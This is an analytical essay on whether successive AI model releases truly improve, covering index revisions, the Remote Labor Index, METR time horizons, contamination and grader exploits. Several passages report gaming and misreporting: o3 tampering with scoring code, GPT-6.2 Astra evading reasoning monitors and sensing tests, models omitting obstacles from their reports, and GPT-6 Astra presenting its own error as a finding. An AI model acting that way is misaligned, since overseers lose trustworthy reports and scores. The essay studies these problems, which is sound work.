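The benchmark partly rewards models for checking their work. Fable 5 looked at images of its own files about 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 about 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so about once in ten tasks. The two Claude models also led on presentation. A new release could therefore score higher by inspecting its work more often, which would help users but is different from improving its analysis.

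### When the index changes under the models

Artificial Analysis includes the AA-Briefcase rating in its Intelligence Index. It freezes each model's rating when the model is added and converts it with (Elo − 500)/2000, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so a 100-point Elo lead adds only 0.75 index points. Freezing the ratings keeps old index scores from changing when new models are added, but models added months apart are rated against different sets of opponents.

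Freezing can't protect a score from a change in the index itself. Fable 5 has had at least three scores at its highest setting:

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 64.9 | | | |
| July | 60 | 61 | 59 | |
| September | 62 | 63 | 61 | 66 |

The June score comes from *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the July scores from *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and the September scores from Artificial Analysis. Three models from two developers each rose by exactly two points between July and September. A revised index would explain these identical increases, which separate model updates almost certainly wouldn't produce.

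Comparing scores from different dates gives the wrong gain. Fable 5.1's score of 66 is 1.1 points above Fable 5's June score but 4 points above Fable 5's September score. Fable 5.2's score of 65 is a 16-point lead on the revised index, although it looks like a decline from Fable 5.1's 66.

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, changed its AI Productivity Index (APEX) in a similar way. The index tests models on the work of investment bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors. GPT-5 at high effort scored 64.2% on the first version. Mercor then doubled the number of cases per profession from 50 to 100 and updated its grading method, and GPT-5 at the same setting scored 67.0%. Because the model was the same, the 2.8-point rise came from the new cases, the new grading or chance.

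Differences of that size are common between neighboring releases. On the company's software benchmark, Opus 4.8 at high effort scored 45.3% and Opus 4.7 at max scored 41.3%, a gap well inside the combined margin of error of about 9 points. Fable 5 then scored 65.5%, a gain too large to attribute to sampling error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) describes it as the largest jump the company has recorded between consecutive frontier releases.

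### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept an AI agent's work. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects are past Upwork freelance jobs, with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The median job took a person 11.5 hours. Many projects involve 3D models, video, audio or architecture. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

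Unlike an Elo rating, this scale doesn't depend on which other models take part. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

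Scale Labs says it scores models on 230 private projects and has published the other 10. But GPT-5.5's score of 6.25% is exactly 15 of 240 projects and doesn't match any whole number out of 230. The other leaderboard scores also fit 240. The 10 public projects could affect the smallest gains, since a developer might have trained on them, but they can contribute at most about 4 percentage points.

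The table compares several steps with the noise that 240 projects would produce. The lower figure in the last column assumes the two models' results are independent. The higher one uses the standard-error rule for similar models tested on the same tasks.

| Step | Scores | Accepted projects | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus to Opus 4.6 | 2.5% to 4.2% | 6 to 10 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | 4.2% to 8.3% | 10 to 20 | 1.9 to 2.7 |
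| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 8.3% to 15.8% | 20 to 38 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
| Fable 5 to Opus 5.5 | 15.8% to about 21% | 38 to about 50 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 | about 21% to 41.3% | about 50 to 99 | 4.9 to 6.8 |

The early gains between releases are close to what chance could produce, but the last is far too large for that. Early scores were too near zero for the index to separate releases, so Scale Labs also publishes Elo ratings from direct comparisons between agents, with the human freelancers fixed at 1,000. Those ratings placed newer models ahead of older ones even when nearly all of them were failing.

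The improvement may not come from the models alone, because the test setup also changed. In the original tests, agents worked in either a command line or a simulated desktop, with a cap of $30 per project, and the leaderboard reported each agent's better result. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety used Codex CLI or Claude Code with the ability to operate desktop programs. It allowed up to 24 hours per project and supplied a powerful graphics chip where needed. It also added a second agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision.

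Incomplete deliverables, such as truncated videos and missing files, made up 35.7% of the early failures. More time and a reviewer should prevent many of these, so part of the doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 probably comes from the new setup. The leaderboard lists Opus 4.6 only in an older setup, Claude Cowork, so the effect of the new setup can't be separated from that of the model.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both ran in the new setup, but their budgets differed. Opus 4.8 had $50 per project and Fable 5 had $150, because Fable 5's tokens cost more and a lower cap would have cut off too many projects. The Center plans to study how spending affects the results.

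The same questions about the harness, budget and effort setting apply to Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5. Changing the harness has moved scores by 5 to 15 points on other benchmarks. If 10 of the 20 points came from a better setup, the remaining 10 would still be at least 2.5 standard errors. If 15 did, the top of that range, the remaining 5 could be due to chance.

### Who graded the projects

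Human grading is essential on this index, and the Center for AI Safety has shown why. It built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge matched the human verdicts on four older models, which had a combined acceptance rate of 3.3%. It then applied the judge to two newer ones:

| Model | Human reviewers | Automated judge |
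|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but exaggerated the progress. Comparing human scores for the old models with automated scores for the new ones would have shown acceptance rising more than fivefold, when it had roughly doubled or tripled.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can make a mistake. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model supposedly behind it was a crude, untextured shape. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work agents still do badly.

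Anthropic's 41.3% and 21% continue the Center's series if both come from human reviewers. If an automated judge produced them, the models' order would probably hold but the sizes of the scores would not, and Opus 5.5's 21% would be hard to distinguish from the 18.8% that the automated judge gave Opus 4.8.

Human verdicts are also uncertain. Scale Labs takes a majority vote of three reviewers and reports that they agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement that high is easy to reach when almost everything fails, since two reviewers who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how reliably reviewers judge borderline work, which is probably far more common at a 41% acceptance rate.

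The Center also found that AI success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time the freelancer had needed. In software, by contrast, projects that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. A gain on this index therefore can't be converted into a longer time horizon.

### When two records disagree

Fable 5.2 scores nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but Opus 5.5 is rated 36 points higher on GDPval-AA. Mowshowitz reports that Opus 5.5 also leads on AA-Briefcase. He points out that neither GDPval-AA nor AA-Briefcase is fully objective, because a judge evaluates the deliverables. Reviewers also judge the Remote Labor Index, so the clearer difference is that its reviewers are supposed to be human.

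Part of the contrast could come from the threshold. If most of an agent's work falls just short of what a client would accept, a modest improvement can make many projects acceptable. If the quality of each model's work follows a normal curve with the same spread, going from 21% to 41% takes a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. The better model would then win about 66% of direct comparisons, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Fable 5.2 is instead 36 points behind, so the threshold alone can't reconcile the two results.

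The difference in tasks is a more likely reason. GDPval-AA consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many Remote Labor Index projects require an agent to operate design, audio and video software. A model could improve a lot at the second kind of work and hardly at all at the first. The harnesses also differ, since GDPval-AA runs every model in Stirrup without a reviewing agent.

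Results on the smaller professional benchmarks in Anthropic's release were mixed. In Mowshowitz's summary, which mostly compares Fable 5.2 with the best earlier Claude model, the AutomationBench score rose from 42.5% to 51.4%, essentially because the model spent more. OfficeQA Pro, a test of questions about office documents, rose from 69% to 73%. PhysicianBench, a medical test, fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributes to noise in its system card. The 4-point rise on OfficeQA Pro could also be noise, unless that test has many more tasks than PhysicianBench.

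## Successive releases on long software tasks

A program can check whether software does what it should, whereas professional work needs a judge. METR uses software tasks that can be checked this way for the longest record that places several generations of models on one scale. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR, and its chart runs from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Each model's score is its time horizon, a length of human working time, so one scale can cover both a model that manages a few seconds of work and one that manages a day's. On an ordinary benchmark, either the first would score near zero or the second near 100%.

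### From task lengths to a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that a typical task had about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. The professionals know their field but not the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

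Each model then attempts each task six to eight times. METR picks the harness after trying the model on a separate set of practice tasks, and several people review any run that may have passed the check by cheating. It assumes that a model's chance of success, p, depends on the length of the task, t:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

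The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, σ(x) equals 0.8 when e^x equals 4, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4, and

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's first published horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them, 4^(1/β), is 10.7, so the slope β is about 0.58. With that slope, the curve predicts that Opus 4.5 passes 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 28% of 24-hour tasks. Success falls slowly with length, so a model with a five-hour horizon still fails many short tasks.

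The size of a gain depends on the success rate at which the time horizon is measured. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5 at its release as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon rose by only two minutes, so anyone who needs work done reliably would see almost no change.

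Some of that contrast may come from the curve fitting. METR later compared several ways of fitting the data by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and giving every model the same slope worked best. With a shared slope, the ratio between two models' 80% horizons equals the ratio between their 50% horizons, so Opus 4.5 would lead GPT-5 by the same factor at both levels.

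METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time. It does this separately for each model, which affects comparisons between models.

### What the record can separate

The table shows some of METR's estimates in minutes, with 95% intervals, for the original test and its successor.

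| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025) | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 109 (48 to 235) | not rerun |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

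Progress over years is clear. On version 1.1, GPT-4's interval ends at 7 minutes and Sonnet 3.7's begins at 32 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.5, released nine months after Sonnet 3.7, begins well above the end of Sonnet 3.7's.

Neighboring releases are much harder to tell apart. The version 1.0 estimates for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 rise in order of release, but each lies inside the other two models' intervals. If the errors for o3 and GPT-5 were independent, GPT-5's lead would be only 0.8 standard errors (on a logarithmic scale, because the intervals are lopsided). A model would have needed a horizon about 2.6 times as long as o3's to be clearly ahead of it. At the pace METR was then measuring, an increase of that size would take more than seven months, and leading developers release new models more often than that.

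Later models have even wider intervals. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee (2026) concludes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. METR's David Rein gave a similar warning: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

METR argues that the intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks. They show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and METR notes that they overstate the variation from rerunning a model on the existing ones. Because every model attempts the same tasks, an unusually easy set would lengthen every horizon, and much of the error would cancel in a comparison. Wang measured this benefit of pairing on short benchmarks. For GPT-5's lead over o3 to be significant, the errors in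 the two estimates would need a correlation of about 0.84. That is plausible for similar models, but METR's published intervals can't confirm it because METR resampled separately for each model. As with Elo ratings, resampling the tasks for both models together would show whether the lead is significant.

### The same models on different tasks

METR's revision of the test shows that the errors are only partly shared. For version 1.1, released in early 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models.

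The move from version 1.0 to version 1.1 of the task set changed models' horizons by different factors. GPT-5's rose by 55%, o3's by 29% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from a factor of 2.1 to 1.5. Comparing scores from different versions is even more misleading. GPT-5's horizon on version 1.1 is 2.3 times o3's on version 1.0, but the ratio is 1.5 when both are measured on version 1.0 and 1.8 when both are measured on version 1.1.

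METR also moved the test from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. With the move to Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270, so Opus's lead shrank from 2.4 times to 1.6. Task-by-task comparisons found a significant difference for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. The differences for the other three, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, could be due to chance. On the new tasks, three models scored nearly the same in both frameworks. METR also found little difference when it compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses.

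The long-term trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

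Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on version 1.0 and 131 days on version 1.1, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models released before 2023.

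### Doublings of different sizes

A chart of time horizons invites the reader to treat every doubling as an equal step. METR's formula assumes this, because the odds of success depend on the logarithm of the human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's data for 26 models. In the simpler of their two new models, the odds that AI system j passes a task of length t follow

log(p/(1 − p)) = αⱼ − β f(log₂ t)

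Here αⱼ is the system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian estimated its shape from the data, requiring only that longer tasks never get easier, and used the same f for every system. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than a baseline with a straight line and a shared slope. That baseline had beaten METR's original method on 11 of 12 measures.

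The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 25-minute task in METR's set is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one, so a small increase in ability can raise a model's horizon from one end of this range to the other. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had one of 40 minutes, so most of that tenfold gain is in the flat region.

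This matters more for interpreting the older gains than for comparing current models, whose horizons lie in the range where the line is nearly straight. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute the exponential growth on the chart, since calculating a horizon doesn't involve release dates.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 went from 14.5 hours to 7

METR published a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Less than two weeks later, it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to just under 12 hours. The fit had penalized large values of β, the curve's slope, which made every curve a little too shallow. Most of the tasks are much shorter than a strong model's horizon, so they mainly determine the short end of the curve, and a shallower curve from there crosses 50% at a longer task length. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed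 older models' less. The mistake had therefore exaggerated both the horizons and the gains between older and newer models.

METR then examined how much other reasonable choices would change the result. The table shows its estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14.5 hours |
| Penalty removed | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 hours |
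| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour figure is odd because it describes a better performance than the model's real one. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which the logistic curve treats as extremely unlikely. Failing a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success lowers the fit's log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a task with a predicted 50% chance. These failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the curve steepened. The 50% horizon fell by a quarter, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A release that fixed only these failures would score lower than its predecessor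 on METR's headline measure.

The private-task result has a different cause. About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Excluding the public tasks changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimizing a program. Even so, a handful of tasks of one type account for almost five hours of its horizon.

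The public tasks also account for much of the newer model's lead. Lee notes that its 12-hour estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. If GPT-5.2's horizon changes as little as most models' do when the public tasks are removed, the lead shrinks from 100% to about 20%.

The remaining adjustments concern the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have human timings. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate is too high. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how far the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. That gives the 7 hours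 38 minutes in the table, but METR considers it very uncertain, because adding a realistic amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

Correcting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so a task that half the people failed can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that this correction raises horizons by 28% to 47%, so the two corrections could largely cancel out. METR also found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave a model's horizon inside its confidence interval, which supports METR's view that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis.

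### When the tasks run out

Estimating a model's time horizon means finding the point on a curve between the tasks it passes and the tasks it fails, so the benchmark needs both. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 contains none longer than 30 hours. When a model passes many of the longest tasks, the data don't set an upper limit on its horizon.

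Claude Mythos Preview reached this point in May 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts its 50% horizon at roughly 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours at 80%. Those two figures imply that β is 1, and the formula then simplifies to

p = h/(h + t)

The model should pass 67% of eight-hour tasks and 35% of 30-hour ones, so METR's set contains no tasks that the model should reliably fail. A successor with twice the horizon should pass 80% and 52%. That is a gain of 13 to 17 points on the 31 long tasks, where the standard error of a model's average score is about 8 points. A doubling of the horizon would barely be detectable, and smaller gains would be indistinguishable from noise. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

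Mythos Preview was the last model on that chart. METR had also skipped some earlier releases, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because it has limited capacity and an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Others have estimated the missing horizons by extrapolating from combined benchmark scores. Naam describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five index points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. METR could not check that estimate with Version 1.1, since its longest task is 30 hours.

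Writing longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that each new generation of harder benchmarks costs more to create than the last. Skilled people's time is a large part of the expense, because someone has to do the tasks to establish how long they take. Longer tasks are also harder to define. METR (2026) observes that people usually do months-long work with others, whereas every task in its set is self-contained. It asks what a three-year horizon would mean, since the AI might match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone, and the existing tasks can't distinguish the two.

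### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its next attempt on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that could speed up AI research. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

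The longer tasks address the missing upper limit, but their lengths are harder to measure. METR had already estimated, rather than timed, the lengths of 26 of its 31 longest tasks, and timing people on even longer ones is more expensive. A new set of tasks can also change the apparent gain between two releases, as version 1.1 did for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. A new model's horizon can therefore be compared with an older model's only if METR has run both on the new set.

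The open-ended tasks test judgment, which the earlier chart left out almost entirely. In one, models design a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. In another, models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring the arguments and that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's view unless the bar is lower than the one METR's researchers would use in their own work.

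The models seem to have improved at designing evaluations over the year, but the ratings are too coarse to distinguish consecutive releases. The ratings also come from a few researchers, so they have the problems of human judging that automatically checked tasks avoid.

The gap between the two kinds of task may come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. A new release could therefore improve a lot on METR's checkable tasks but much less on tasks that require judgment. OpenAI's researchers have seen models succeed less often on the tasks they assign in daily work than on METR's original set. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated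 a 46% success rate in October on research tasks of two to four hours.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends to remain hard to establish on tasks without a checkable answer.

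## Whether higher scores mean better work

A newer release might beat an older one by several standard errors on the same tasks, with the same harness and judge, and still be no better at the work. The tasks may have been in its training data, it may have satisfied the judge without doing the job, or it may have improved only at the kind of task that fits in a benchmark.

### Tasks seen in training

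Developers train models on text from the internet, which can include a benchmark's tasks and their solutions. This contamination tends to favor the newer release, because its training data usually runs to a later date. A paired comparison can't cancel an advantage that only one model has. If 10% of the tasks were in a new model's training data, and it passes all of them where it would otherwise have passed half, its score rises by 5 points. On a 500-task benchmark, that is enough to make two equally able models look significantly different.

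SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its tasks are real bugs from public projects, and the fixes are public too. Digital Applied (2026) says OpenAI abandoned the benchmark because of contamination. It also found that developers had submitted their own results for 99 of the 100 models on one SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in June 2026.

One way to avoid testing a model on tasks it saw in training is to use tasks newer than its training data. However, there are few recent tasks, and with 50 of them the gain between two similar models has a standard error of about 7 points. Recent tasks may also be harder than older ones, so a lower score on them could mean either that they are harder or that the model had seen the older tasks. Running the predecessor on the same recent tasks helps to separate these explanations. If both models' scores fall by the same amount, the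 recent tasks are probably harder, but if only the new model's score falls, it had probably seen the older ones.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar check by Epoch AI using a benchmark based on Slay the Spire, a strategy game that is nearly a decade old and widely discussed online. GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of runs at the hardest difficulty, compared with about 85% for top human players. In the sequel, released this year, Astra wins 35% and top players about 95%. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Astra is also closer to the human level there, whereas reliance on memorized strategies would put it further away. Some knowledge of the first game could still help with the second, since the two are related.

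### Shortcuts that satisfy the grader

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the way a task is graded. In 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of its attempts at RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at METR's broader set of software tasks. Sometimes o3 tampered with the code that timed or scored its work. RE-Bench tasks let the model see the scoring code, which makes cheating easier and may explain much of the difference.

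Testers have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 pass honestly, 10 pass by cheating and 40 fail. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 56% if the tester discards those runs. A newer release can therefore score higher because the scoring rule changed, or because the model cheats more often and the rule counts cheating as success. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when a user would receive useless work, but it may understate what the model could do if it followed the rules. Testers can find that out only by closing the loophole and rerunning the task.

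Testers can review suspicious runs by hand, as METR does, and also hide some of the tests from the model. If the model passes the visible tests much more often than the hidden ones, it has fitted its work to the visible tests.

Reading a model's reasoning can also reveal shortcuts, but this may be getting harder. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. Both 6.2 models were also more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work, so a judge that relies on their own accounts would overrate them.

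Closing a loophole in a benchmark can reverse the trend in its scores. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* gives an example from TASTE, Anthropic's test of judgment about AI safety research. With one shortcut removed, scores decline over time, and some fall below chance, particularly among OpenAI's models. A model that knew nothing would score at chance, so a score below chance means that the model consistently disagrees with the answer key. Mowshowitz suggests that the key may partly reflect one research philosophy. If so, neither a fall nor a rise in scores would show whether newer models have better or worse judgment.

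### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff tested six models on 11 tasks of the kind they do themselves, in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task, with no human help.

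Epoch graded the models' outputs against rubrics based on what it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the rubric items (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye stress that this doesn't mean the models can do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those outputs if an employee had submitted them.

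Most of the failures were errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Both models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

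Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, the threshold at which Epoch would hand over the work. The two models in the title lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the leading models had gained on the index without meeting that standard. Because the older and newer models all failed it, the standard can't show whether the newer ones came closer.

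The rubric scores can show smaller gains, but 11 tasks with one attempt each measure them only roughly. If a model's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average has a standard error of about 7.5. Even if the two releases are compared task by task, the new one would need to lead by about 15 points for the gain to be statistically significant.

The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Adding a task with a perfect score to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to 68%, so dropping solved tasks hides some progress. Epoch's staff also have a personal interest in whether a machine can do their jobs, although concrete errors such as the misread experiment don't depend on their opinion.

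### What agents complete inside OpenAI and Google

AI developers have a much larger supply of real tasks. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

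These figures don't show whether a particular release caused the gain, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 during that period. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

The mix of assignments matters because success varies widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the work and serving code made up the rest, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no change in the model. A change in the mix could also lower the overall rate if researchers gave better models harder work.

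OpenAI's success rates can be converted into time horizons with METR's curve. Placing each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives these rough estimates:

| Estimated horizon | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon barely changed, but it is extrapolated far below the two-hour tasks, and the rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could put it anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes in March and from 12 to 20 in October. Still, the apparent rate of progress can depend heavily on the success rate chosen.

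### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these internal data contradict the benchmark trend. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google published similar data for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

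Naam compares these lengths with the 80% time horizons that the Epoch Capabilities Index would predict. The predictions are about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, was off by a factor of more than 100. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implies, so the gap is widening.

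He attributes this to benchmarks favoring tasks a program can grade, while real work is messier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is consistent with his view of the present. It concludes that AI has automated some components of Google's AI research but has not significantly accelerated that research from end to end.

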